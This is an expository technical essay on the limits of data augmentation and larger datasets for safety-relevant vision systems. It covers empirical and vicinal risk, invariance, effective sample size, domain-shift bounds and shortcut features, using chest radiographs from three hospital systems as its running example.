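# The limits of data augmentation and larger datasets in safety-relevant vision systems

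## What are augmentation and data collection meant to do, and what does safety require?

A computer vision system takes in an image and answers a question about it, such as whether a chest X-ray shows signs of pneumonia or where the pedestrians are in a frame from a car's camera. Most such systems are neural networks, which developers train on large collections of images labelled with the right answers. Systems that do well in the laboratory often do worse at a new hospital or in unfamiliar weather. Developers usually respond by collecting more images or by using data augmentation, which means making altered copies of the images they have (turned a few degrees or slightly recoloured, for example) and training on the copies too.

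Data augmentation and larger datasets both serve a goal from statistics. We need to state that goal exactly before we can ask whether it is also what a hospital or a carmaker needs.

### Training minimises an average

A network is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and f(x) is its output for the image x. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 weights. A loss function measures how far each output is from the label. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of images, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch. Zech and colleagues stopped training when three passes through the data brought no improvement on a held-out set of images.

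In 1991 Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the reasoning behind procedures of this kind. Images x arrive independently from some fixed distribution P, which nobody knows, and a "supervisor" attaches the label y by a rule that is also fixed and unknown. The developer wants a low expected loss over everything that P can produce. This is the true risk:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

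If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the true risk is simply the probability of error. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has P. So the developer minimises a substitute, the average loss over the n training examples, which is the empirical risk:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In Vapnik's own application, reading the digits of US zip codes, n was 9,709. With more examples from P the substitute generally gets closer to the real thing, and in this framework that is the whole purpose of a larger dataset. (Developers also collect images in order to change P, by adding a new hospital or a new city. That is a different operation, though both go by the name of data collection.)

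The framework assumes that the images a system processes in use come from the same distribution P as the training images. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for coping with changed conditions, states that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

### Augmentation as a better sketch of the distribution

Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of images that keep the original label. For example, a program can rotate a photograph of a cat by a random angle and still label it "cat". *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), a review of ways to train with little data, describes changes to the colour channels that make a classifier less sensitive to lighting. A program can also add random noise to the pixel values, roughly like the noise from a grainy sensor. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) counts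 this among the classical augmentations.

To write down what the training program now minimises, let g stand for a transformation, gx for the transformed image, and Q for the distribution from which the program draws g. Chatzipantazis, Pertigkiozolou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization*, give the example of a Q that is uniform over rotations between −30 and 30 degrees. The augmented empirical risk averages over the images and over the transformations:

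R_aug(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_{g∼Q}[loss(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)]

The label yᵢ stays as it was. Since no program can average over infinitely many angles, in practice it draws k transformations g₁, …, g_k and computes

(1/(nk)) Σᵢ Σⱼ loss(f(gⱼxᵢ), yᵢ)

The second formula has the form of an ordinary empirical risk on nk images, but copies of the same image are not independent. Ten rotated copies of one X-ray, for example, still show one patient. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) points out that because of this dependence, the usual statistical guarantees, which assume independent examples, do not apply unchanged.

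In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, gave the practice a statistical reading that later papers still use. Minimising the empirical risk, they observed, amounts to treating P as a set of n spikes, one on each training image, with nothing in between. They replaced each spike with a small cloud of probability Pᵢ around the image xᵢ, its "vicinity", and called the resulting average the vicinal risk:

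R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ loss(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x)

The simplest cloud is a round Gaussian, and when its width is zero the formula reduces to the empirical risk. Augmentation gives the cloud a different shape. Chapelle and colleagues use the example of a developer who enlarges a character-recognition database with shifted and rotated copies. As the number of copies approaches infinity, each character becomes a cloud stretched along its shifted and rotated versions. R_aug is therefore a vicinal risk in which Q sets the shape of the cloud. Chapelle and colleagues credit Vapnik with briefly introducing the vicinal risk principle in 1999, and Chatzipantazis and colleagues cite a use of augmentation from 1992.

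On this reading, larger datasets and augmentation both help the developer approximate the distribution P more closely. Extra images add points to the empirical distribution, and augmentation spreads each point over variants of the same image. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) likewise describes the aim as bringing the empirical risk closer to the true risk when the dataset does not represent the distribution well enough.

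Augmentation can also make the training data a worse approximation of the real distribution. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, but the program still labels it 6. A large enough shift moves the object out of the frame. Full rotation is unsuitable for digits but suits microscope slides of tissue, one of the cases that Bouyahia and colleagues mention. Choosing Q therefore requires human knowledge about the task, and Hounie and colleagues warn that a bad choice can introduce biases that outweigh the benefit. Chatzipantazis and colleagues add that augmentation as commonly practised assumes that users fully know which transformations help, and that they generally do not.

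### Invariance, and being right on average

People often say that augmentation makes a model "invariant" to rotation or to lighting. The word has a strict meaning. A model f is invariant to a set G of transformations if

f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in G.

This definition requires invariance to hold for every image and every transformation in the set, common or rare, so a single exception violates it. The definition does not involve P or Q. Equivariance is a more general property, where the output changes in a fixed, known way when the input does. Invariance is the special case where the output does not change. A network that outlines a tumour should be equivariant to rotation, since the outline should turn with the image.

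A model can learn an invariance from its training examples or have it built into its design. A network that averages its scores over all four quarter-turns of a square image has built-in invariance to quarter-turns, whatever its weights. If an invariance is learned, somebody has to check how far it extends.

A low average loss is a much weaker property than invariance. Suppose a classifier reads every image correctly at every angle between −30 and 30 degrees, except in a band half a degree wide, where it always errs. Under the uniform Q its error rate is 0.5/60, or about 0.8%, yet every image has a rotation that changes the answer, so the classifier is not invariant on any image. An invariant classifier can also fail at its task. In the data that Zech and colleagues took from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% of the radiographs carry the label "pneumonia". A program that labels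 every image "no pneumonia" is invariant to every transformation and agrees with 98.8% of those labels, but it misses every patient who is ill.

Hounie and colleagues deliberately relax the definition. For each image, they take the largest change in loss that any transformation in the set can cause, then average these values over the data distribution to give less weight to "unlikely or pathological cases". This is reasonable for a contest on everyday photographs, but less so in a hospital, where such cases are a fair part of the work.

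### One model, three hospitals

So far P has stayed fixed. Zech and colleagues used radiographs from three American hospital systems: the NIH Clinical Center (112,120 radiographs), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396) and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care (3,807). Each hospital system is a domain, a source of data with its own conditions. If developers train a model on the first two and doctors use it in Indiana, P is the mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai images, and Indiana supplies a different distribution, Q′. Indiana's radiographs are then out-of-distribution (OOD) for this model, meaning that they come from a different distribution than its training data.

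The term also has a narrower use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of methods that flag unfamiliar inputs, notes that most work in that field reserves "OOD" for images of a new class, such as a disease absent from the training labels. The wider sense is more useful here and covers cases like Indiana, where the question about each image is the same but the conditions have changed.

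How much worse can the model do there? The difference between its error in Indiana and its error on the training images splits in two:

R_Q′(f) − R_emp(f) = [R_P(f) − R_emp(f)] + [R_Q′(f) − R_P(f)]

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, classical theory controls the first bracket, the error of estimating P from a sample, but not the second. The second bracket depends on how P and Q′ are related, and nobody can bound it without assuming something about that relation. In the extreme case, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes, no model can cope with a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution. Another hundred thousand radiographs from NIH and Mount Sinai, in the same proportions, would shrink the first bracket and leave the second about the same. The effect of augmentation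 is less clear. Bouyahia and colleagues note that it can move probability onto images that P never produces, but those may not be the images that Indiana produces.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or density. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable scanners from one manufacturer and the emergency department used another make, whose images the hospital's archive stored with the greyscale inverted, so that air appeared white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. If they had trained only on images from the wards, the emergency department's radiographs would have been outside the support of the training data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) measures such gaps with a ratio, ρ, such that any event with at least a given probability in use has at least ρ times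 that probability in training. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and a scanner fault affects 2% of the images in use. Then the fault affects at least 0.2% of the training images, or about 100 in a set of 50,000, which gives the model some examples to learn from. When ρ is zero, there is no such guarantee, and the paper acknowledges that this is true of most cases people care about in practice.

The inverted greyscale is an example of nuisance variation, which is variation in an image that should not affect the answer. Other examples are the make of the scanner and the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens looked different from site to site, which matters because the label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of Mount Sinai's radiographs but only 1.2% of NIH's. (Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its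 images came from portable scanners on the wards, and the software that labelled its reports also assigned the diagnosis more readily.) A model that recognises a Mount Sinai token can therefore raise its estimate of pneumonia and be right more often, without using any information from the lungs. In Indiana, where the rate is 1.0%, the token does not help predict pneumonia. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

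A model that uses the token has lower true risk under P, because the token carries information about the label in that mixture of hospitals. Minimising the average loss therefore favours models that use it.

### What a safety claim needs

A benchmark, the standard test by which developers compare models, usually reports one number, the accuracy over all its images together. Adhikarla and colleagues ask what a score of 99% says about the subsets inside the test set, including ones that its makers never thought of, such as unusual lighting. Simple arithmetic gives part of the answer. Let condition c make up a share p_c of the images, and let R_c(f) be the error rate within it. The overall error is the weighted sum of the R_c, and since none of them can be negative,

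R_c(f) ≤ R_P(f) / p_c

This limit is useful for a common condition. Of the 31,076 portable Mount Sinai radiographs with a recorded department, 2,235 (about 7%) came from the emergency department, so an overall error rate of 1% on that collection would allow an error rate of up to 14% on emergency patients. If a condition makes up only 1% of the images, a model could fail on every one of them and still have an overall error rate of 1%. For a condition outside the support, p_c is zero, and the benchmark score places no limit on the error rate for that condition.

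A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model for its emergency patients needs to know whether the failure rate stays below a stated bound in each named condition, including uncommon ones. The bound may differ between conditions, since a missed pneumonia in intensive care does more harm than a false alarm in an outpatient clinic. Some research measures partly meet this need. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup or domain where the model does worst, and *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) minimises the largest risk across environments instead of the average. However, the worst group can only be identified from among the groups that were recorded.

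Evidence for such a bound is hardest to gather for rare conditions. If a model misreads none of 449 independent images from a condition, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate there is below about 0.7%. With ten images and no misreadings, the tester can rule out only error rates above 26%. Conditions also combine. An image of a child taken on a portable scanner with an inverted greyscale may be hard for the model to read even if each of these conditions alone is easy, and ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the conditions, and the combinations of conditions, that the system will meet in use.

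Invariance would remove a dimension from the table of conditions. If a model's answer never changes when the greyscale is inverted, its error rate on inverted radiographs equals its error rate on the originals, so nobody has to collect inverted ones. The model would still make the same mistakes on both versions. The other way to shrink the table is to limit the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system is permitted to work, for example to adults and two makes of scanner.

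Augmentation and data collection are meant to improve average performance over P. To what extent can they also provide a bound on performance in every condition of the operating domain, and what else can provide that bound where they cannot?

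## How do augmentation and extra samples improve the estimate of true risk?

Collecting more images has the simpler theory. Take a model whose weights no longer change and test it on n new images that come independently from P, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each. The average of the n losses differs from the true risk only through the luck of the draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how large the difference is likely to be:

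Pr(|R_emp(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

If we set the right-hand side to 5% and solve for ε, we get

ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)) ≈ 1.36/√n

With 10,000 images, ε is about 0.014, so a tester can be 95% confident that the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Increasing the number of images a hundredfold, to 1,000,000, narrows the margin tenfold, to 0.14 points.

The inequality holds for any image content and any network size. It is also conservative, because it has to hold even for the most variable loss between 0 and 1. For a model with a true error rate of 1%, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.2 percentage points at 10,000 images.

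The inequality assumes a fixed model, but training picks the weights because they do well on the training images, so the loss on those images tends to underestimate the true risk. One remedy is to require the inequality to hold for all N models that training could have produced, which changes ln 40 to ln(40N). If a computer stores each of the nearly seven million weights in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network in 32 bits, ln N is about 154 million, and ε is 8.8 even with a million training images. This margin is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Developers therefore keep a separate test set, to which Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, and theorists look for better measures than the number of models.

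### Copies of an image are not new images

If the developer makes k transformed copies of each of n images, nk cannot replace n in the inequality, because the inequality requires independent losses and the losses on copies of the same image are not independent.

The loss on a randomly transformed image varies for two reasons. Some images are harder than others, and the between-image variance V_b measures how much the average loss over an image's copies differs from one image to the next. The within-image variance V_w measures how much the loss differs among copies of the same image. Averaging over k copies divides V_w by k and leaves V_b alone, while averaging over n images divides everything by n:

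Var(mean loss) = (V_b + V_w/k) / n

In this example, n = 1,000 and losses are measured in units that give a single loss a variance of 1, the sum of V_b = 0.8 and V_w = 0.2.

| Copies per image | Size of the augmented set | Variance of the mean loss | Independent images with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.00090 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.00082 | 1,220 |
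| 50 | 50,000 | 0.000804 | 1,244 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.00080 | 1,250 |

In this example, unlimited augmented copies of the 1,000 images improve the estimate as much as 250 extra images would. If the two variances were swapped, the copies would be equivalent to 4,000 extra images, so the value of augmentation depends on how much of the variation in loss comes from the transformations. If a model is already invariant to them, its loss is the same on every copy of an image, so V_w = 0 and the copies don't improve the estimate.

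The formula applies to any data that comes in clusters, including successive frames from a car's camera. With the same two variances, 100 independent drives provide no more information than 125 independent frames, however many frames the camera records on each drive.

### Why averaging works, and when

Bouyahia and colleagues trace the general argument for averaging to a 2020 paper by Chen, Dobriban and Lee. The argument concerns a group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. For example, all rotations of a microscope slide form a group. The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the group's transformations can produce from it.

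Suppose that the transformations leave P unchanged, so that a slide is as likely to lie under the microscope at one angle as at any other. Drawing an image from P then amounts to drawing a piece of tissue (the orbit) and afterwards an angle, by pure chance. Now replace the loss at the angle that happened to occur with the average loss over all angles:

h(x) = E_g[loss(f(gx), y)]

Since rotation does not change P, the expected value of h is still the true risk R_P(f). The variance of h is V_b, because averaging removes the part that came from the angle. For example, if a model misreads a slide at one of four quarter-turns, a single image of the slide gives a loss of 0 or 1, depending on the angle, but the average over the quarter-turns is always 0.25. According to Bouyahia and colleagues, Chen, Dobriban and Lee also showed that averaging lowers a set of models' Rademacher complexity, a measure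 of how well they can fit random labels. This matters for training, where the model is not fixed.

Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, expressed the gain as an effective sample size. They divide the variance of the plain average over n images by the variance of the augmented average and call the ratio ϑ². In the notation used here,

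ϑ² = Var(loss on an untransformed image) / (V_b + V_w/k)

Augmenting n images then gives a confidence interval as narrow as the one from ϑ²n untransformed images. In the example, ϑ² approaches 1/0.8 = 1.25, which again gives 1,250 images.

Augmentation can bring this gain in precision even if it changes P. Huang and colleagues show that, for an average, it is enough that the transformations do not increase the variance of a single loss. If they do increase it, augmentation can make the estimate less precise. With a variance of 1 on untransformed images and V_b = 1.1 on transformed ones, an unlimited number of transformed copies of 1,000 images gives only the precision of 909 untransformed images.

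However, when the transformations change the distribution, the narrower interval is centred on the expected loss over transformed images, which may not equal the true risk. Suppose a model misreads 4% of upright radiographs and 9% of randomly rotated ones. If the hospital takes all its radiographs upright, the true risk is 4%, but the augmented estimate converges to 9% as more samples are added.

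Microscope slides meet the strict condition, or nearly do. Chest radiographs and road scenes do not meet it for large rotations, because both have a right way up. Changing colours can even change the correct label. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (Miao, Rainforth and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of changing yellow to green, after which a leaf is still a leaf but a lemon becomes a lime. Hounie and colleagues try to limit the damage from unsuitable transformations by treating augmentation as a constraint whose weight adjusts during training.

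Even when augmentation leaves P unchanged, it is not guaranteed to reduce the variance of quantities other than averages. The risk of a trained model is one such quantity, because it depends on the training images in a complicated way. Huang and colleagues showed that augmentation can make this risk vary more from one training set to the next in ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. This can happen even in one dimension, with transformations that leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged. In their simulations, augmentation increased the variance of the risk while reducing that of the fitted coefficients.

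They also studied regression without the penalty, in high dimensions. When the number of coefficients was close to n, augmentation stabilised the fit. When it was close to nk, the risk grew without limit. This second effect arises when the developer makes a fixed set of k copies before training, which is a reason to draw fresh copies on every pass through the data. Image-training programs can do this with little extra computation. The results refute the general claim that augmentation reduces variance, but they do not predict what it will do in a particular vision system, because all these models are far simpler than a deep network.

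### How many copies does it take?

A training program that generates new augmented copies on each pass usually applies one random transformation to each image. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (Balestriero, Misra and LeCun, 2022) describes this as Monte Carlo estimation, or estimating an average by random sampling. The program uses the loss on one transformed copy to estimate h(x), the expected loss over all transformations of the image.

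To see how good such estimates are, they needed the exact value. They wrote each transformation as a matrix that multiplies the pixel values of the image, which allowed them to calculate the mean and variance of the transformed image without any sampling. For a linear model with squared error, the expected loss is then

E_g‖y − f(gx)‖² = ‖y − f(x̄)‖² + (variance of f(gx) over g)

where x̄ is the average of all the copies. For random shifts, x̄ is a blurred version of the image. The first part is the error on this average image, and the second is a penalty on any change in the output when the image moves. Augmentation adds this penalty to the training loss without the developer ever writing it down.

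One paper compared the exact loss with the sampled loss for a single constructed image of 64 × 64 pixels under random shifts. The sampled loss needed between 1,000 and 10,000 copies to be accurate. (The abstract gives a looser figure of "tens of thousands".) This is roughly as expected, because Monte Carlo error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to a hundredth of the spread among single copies takes 10,000 draws.

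Having more training images can reduce the number of augmented copies each one needs. In a second experiment, Balestriero and colleagues fitted linear regressions to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, again with random shifts. Even with thousands of training images, each image needed at least 50 copies to match the performance of a model fitted to the exact expected loss, and 50 copies were not enough when there were fewer images.

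The regression uses 50 copies because fitting it requires estimating how every pair of pixels varies together across the copies, which probably takes many more draws than estimating the average loss of a fixed model. For that average, shown in the table above, ten copies were nearly as good as an unlimited number.

Both counts come from linear models with squared error and translations. For non-linear models, the paper gives approximations that assume small transformations, but it gives no count for deep networks. The figure of 10,000 copies per image is therefore not a requirement for a hospital's classifier.

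An experiment from 2021 gives some idea of what happens in deep networks. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, trained a residual network, a common type of deep image classifier, on the 100 classes of everyday objects in the CIFAR-100 dataset. The augmentations were crops and left-right flips. They tuned the learning rate and the length of training separately for each setting:

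- Without augmentation the network reached 61.4% accuracy on test images.
- With one random copy of each image per batch it reached 74.1%, after 256 passes through the data.
- With 16 copies of each image per batch it reached 74.3%, after 128 passes.

A network that sees a freshly augmented copy of each image on every pass has seen 256 copies of each after 256 passes, so the 50 passes in the linear experiment are not unusual. Using 16 copies of each image at a time makes the estimate of the expected loss less noisy at each step, which added 0.2 points. The other 12.7 points came with augmentation itself. Fort and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps by changing the expected loss, and that the noise from sampling transformations is slightly harmful.

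This gain is much larger than we would expect from the modest gain in precision for a fixed model. This is probably because a network changes during training and can lower its loss by memorising particular images, which fresh copies make harder. A theory that explains this needs a measure of how much the trained weights depend on the training set.

### The 2026 bound, term by term

Bouyahia and colleagues build on a bound of exactly this kind. In place of the number of possible models it has the mutual information I(S; θ), which measures how much the trained weights θ reveal about the training set S. A network that ignored its data would have a mutual information of zero, and one that memorised every image would have a very large one. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between true and empirical risk, averaged over repeated draws of the training set, is at most

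√(I(S; θ) / (2n))

If the weights carry 1,000 units of information about the images, the gap is at most 22 percentage points with 10,000 images and at most 2.2 points with a million. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the limit shrinks with the square root of n, provided the information does not grow.

Augmentation complicates matters because the copies depend on one another and may follow a different distribution from the originals. Let P_Q be the distribution that results from drawing an image from P and a transformation from Q. R_aug is the augmented empirical risk, as before, and R_aug,k is its version with k sampled transformations. The gap then splits in three:

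R_P − R_aug,k = [R_P − R_{P_Q}] + [R_{P_Q} − R_aug] + [R_aug − R_aug,k]

Limiting each bracket separately gives the main theorem. For a loss between 0 and 1, with T standing for the k sampled transformations,

average gap ≤ ½ { √(2D(P‖P_Q)) + √(2I(S; θ)/n) + mean over images of √(2I(T; θ | image)/k) }

**The effect of the augmentation distribution.** D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly P_Q approximates P. It is zero when the two are the same and infinite when P produces images that P_Q never does. Neither n nor k appears in this term, so adding images or copies does not reduce it.

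The inverted radiographs from Mount Sinai's emergency department show how large the first term can be. Suppose P is the distribution of radiographs from the wards, none of them inverted, and the program inverts half of its copies at random. Ordinary radiographs are then half as common under P_Q as under P, so D = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the first term is ½√(2 × 0.69) ≈ 0.59. The theorem therefore allows a gap of 59 percentage points even with unlimited data. D would have to be under 0.0002 for this term to fall below one point. The 59 points are an upper limit, and a network might well learn to read both kinds of radiograph with hardly any loss of accuracy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

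The second term, which reflects dependence on the training images, is the earlier bound with the loss averaged over transformations. It shrinks as n grows. Bouyahia and colleagues prove that when the transformations leave P unchanged, the averaging never increases the mutual information and usually lowers it. This part of the theorem comes closest to explaining why augmentation discourages memorising.

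**Dependence on the particular copies.** The third term arises because the program samples k transformations instead of using them all. It is small when little can be inferred from the weights about which transformations the program drew. It is zero if the program applies every transformation to every image, as it can with the four quarter-turns.

Stronger augmentation moves the first two terms in opposite directions. For example, when the data follow a bell curve and augmentation adds random noise, the second term tends to zero as the noise grows, while the first increases without limit. The best strength lies between these extremes and depends on the data.

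Bouyahia and colleagues tested the theorem with small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, while gradually increasing the size of random rotations and shifts. The estimated bound rose with the strength of the augmentation and closely followed the measured gap. Most of the bound came from the first term, the penalty for the augmentation distribution. The evidence for the beneficial effect is weaker. They write in the discussion that moderate augmentation reduces the information terms, but in the results caption they describe those terms as relatively stable across all strengths. They also had to use additional neural networks to estimate the divergence and the mutual information, so the resulting number is an estimate of a bound and cannot serve as a certificate for a working system.

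### Which risk do these results bound?

Suppose a pneumonia model has a true error rate of 5% on a mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs and 20% on radiographs from Indiana. If testers measure an error rate of exactly 5% on 10,000 images from the mixture, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. With the same measured rate on a million images, the interval is 4.86% to 5.14%. Both intervals contain the true risk on the mixture, but neither comes near the 20% error rate in Indiana. The extra images only make the estimate for the mixture more precise.

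Augmented copies do not change this. An unlimited number of augmented copies of the 1,000 images is equivalent to 1,250 images drawn from P, and only when the transformations leave P unchanged.

A developer who knows that the emergency department inverts its greyscale can still prepare for it by inverting half the augmented copies, which puts images like the department's into P_Q. This may be the best thing to do, but it only loosens the 2026 bound, adding the 59 points above, because the theorem concerns risk on the wards' radiographs, none of which are inverted. Bouyahia and colleagues point out that the first term vanishes if one measures risk under P_Q instead. The guarantee then covers a distribution that the developer designed, half of it inverted radiographs from the wards. More ward images or copies cannot show whether the emergency department's radiographs, which come from different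 scanners and patients, resemble those inverted ones.

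## Why does a low estimated risk not imply invariance?

Even a model trained on unlimited images from P might change its answer when a technician rotates the radiograph. An invariant model must keep its answer on rotated images, but risk is an average over P, and some of those images are rare or absent in P.

*Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the average error from the error under the worst transformation for each image. The classifier that errs only in a half-degree band of a 60-degree range has an average error of 0.8% and a worst-case error of 100%. If there are only k transformations, all equally likely, the worst-case error is at most k times the average, because an image misclassified under even one transformation counts as at least 1/k of an error. With four quarter-turns and an average error of 1%,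 for example, the model misclassifies at most 4% of the images at one or more turns. This bound doesn't apply to a continuous range of angles, which has no finite k. Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained with plain augmentation learned only limited invariance, even when they were equally accurate.

### When the mix of conditions changes

An opponent who always picks the worst angle is an extreme case. More often, a condition that was rare in training becomes common in use. Let p(x, y) be the density of P over pairs of image and label, and q(x, y) the density of the distribution in use, Q′. Suppose that no pair is more than B times as likely in use as in training, so that q ≤ B·p everywhere. Then, for any loss that is never negative,

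R_Q′(f) = ∫ loss(f(x), y) q(x, y) ≤ B ∫ loss(f(x), y) p(x, y) = B·R_P(f)

The model in the earlier example has a true risk of 1% and misreads every image from a condition that makes up 1% of the training distribution. At a new hospital, the same condition makes up 20% of the images, so B is 0.20/0.01 = 20 and the upper bound on the error rate is 20 × 1% = 20%. The actual error rate is also 20%, so nobody can tighten the bound without knowing which kinds of images the model misreads.

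*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides (Ben-David, 2012), gives the bound with C = 1/B and points out two drawbacks. First, the bound can become meaningless if the error cannot approach zero. For example, if 2% of labels are wrong at random, no model can get its measured error below 2%, so with B = 20 the bound is at least 40%. Second, a limit on the ratio at every point is a strong assumption, and estimating the ratio may take unrealistically large samples from the new place.

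### Images that training never produces

If Q′ produces images that P never does, p is zero where q is not, so no finite B exists. A model with a true risk of zero on the radiographs from Mount Sinai's wards could misread every inverted radiograph from the emergency department. The density-ratio bound therefore doesn't limit the model's risk in that department, however many ward images the developer has.

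Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could do better, especially if it also had unlabelled images from the emergency department. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this situation. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from the target distribution, where the model will work. They examined three assumptions that might make success possible:

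- Covariate shift: any given image has the same correct label in both places (or the same probabilities of each label), and only the frequencies of the images differ.
- Small distance: the two sets of images look alike to the class of classifiers from which the developer chooses. The distance d compares the probability of regions where two classifiers in the class disagree.
- Small joint error: some single classifier in the class does well in both places. The joint error λ is the lowest achievable sum of its two error rates.

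Earlier work from 2006 had shown that the last two together are enough, through a bound of the form

R_Q′(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d + λ

Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. In one of their examples, the training points lie on a line at the odd positions 1, 3, …, 11, all labeled 0, and the target points lie at the even positions 0, 2, …, 10, all labeled 1. No position occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds trivially. Each classifier is a threshold that assigns 1 to points left of a cut and 0 to points right of it. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each set, and adding more points makes the difference arbitrarily small. Yet a threshold that classifies every training point correctly misclassifies all the target points, or all but one.

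The general proof uses two possible worlds. Both worlds have the same correct labels for every image that the training distribution can produce, but the correct label for the target images is always 1 in one world and always 0 in the other. A learner gets the same data in both worlds and so outputs the same classifier. Its target error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Formally, for every learner and every sample size, there is a labelling under which the target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Collecting more of the same data therefore does not help.

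They also looked at reweighting, a common technique that gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the target ones. Let the training points spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. All target points lie above 0.9. The best threshold for the training data cuts at 0.7 and is wrong on every target point if their label is 1. Reweighting fixes this completely. If the target labels are 0 instead, the plain threshold is right everywhere and reweighting makes it wrong everywhere. The developer sees the same data in both cases. (In this simple version the labels above 0.9 conflict between training and target. The proof avoids this by placing the two sets at alternating positions, as in the example above.)

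These theorems cover only the worst case, and real labels, such as those from an emergency department, are not chosen to defeat an algorithm. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead average the target error over a distribution of possible tasks, though somebody has to supply that distribution. The additive bound also still holds outside the support. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) stresses that bounds of this family do not need common support, but argues that the guarantees do not match how people use them to justify algorithms. The bound is hard to apply in practice because, although a developer can estimate d from unlabelled images, λ depends on target labels that the developer lacks.

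A small overlap between the two distributions does not solve the problem either. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples are essentially unchanged if every point has some very small probability under both. B is then finite but very large. If B is a million, guaranteeing 1% error in use requires a true risk of one in a hundred million.

### A shortcut that survives unlimited data

The failures discussed so far come from images that are rare or absent in training. A model can also fail because it has learned the training distribution correctly.

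Suppose half of the patients in a training set are ill. The visible anatomy gives the right answer for 90% of images, at every hospital. A scanner mark in the corner gives the right answer for 95% of the training images, because the ward with the sickest patients has its own scanner. Given the label, whether the mark is right is independent of whether the anatomy is right. The training distribution then looks like this:

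| | Mark right | Mark wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy right | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Anatomy wrong | 9.5% | 0.5% |

When the mark and the anatomy agree, the classifier should follow both. They disagree on 14% of the images, and the mark is right on about 68% of those. The best classifier that can use both features on this distribution therefore always follows the mark, and it scores 95%. At a hospital where the mark is unrelated to illness, the same classifier scores 50%. A classifier that follows the anatomy scores 90% in both places.

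More data make a developer more likely to choose the wrong rule. A developer who has only 100 training images and keeps whichever of the two rules scores better on them will pick the one based on anatomy only about 7% of the time, by chance. With 1,000 images this happens less than once in 100,000 attempts, and with unlimited images it never happens.

The new hospital in this example uses the same scanners and marks, so nothing lies outside the support. A wrong mark is ten times as common there (50% of images instead of 5%), so B = 10. The bound for the mark rule is 10 × 5% = 50%, which equals its actual error. The bound for the anatomy rule is 10 × 10% = 100%, but its actual error is only 10%, so the rule with the better guarantee performs worse at the new hospital.

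Rotating the training images doesn't change the table, because the mark turns with the image and still predicts the label 95% of the time. The same is true of crops that keep the corner, noise that leaves the mark readable, and any other transformation that preserves the mark's information about the label. The model may be perfectly invariant to rotation and still depend on the scanner.

Randomising the mark works. If the program pastes a randomly chosen mark over the original in every copy, the mark matches the label only 50% of the time, and the best classifier relies on the anatomy. Randomising only some of the copies can be enough. If a share s of the copies is randomised, the mark matches the label in 0.95(1 − s) + 0.5s of all copies, which falls below 90% once s exceeds 1/9. The best yes-or-no answer then depends only on the anatomy.

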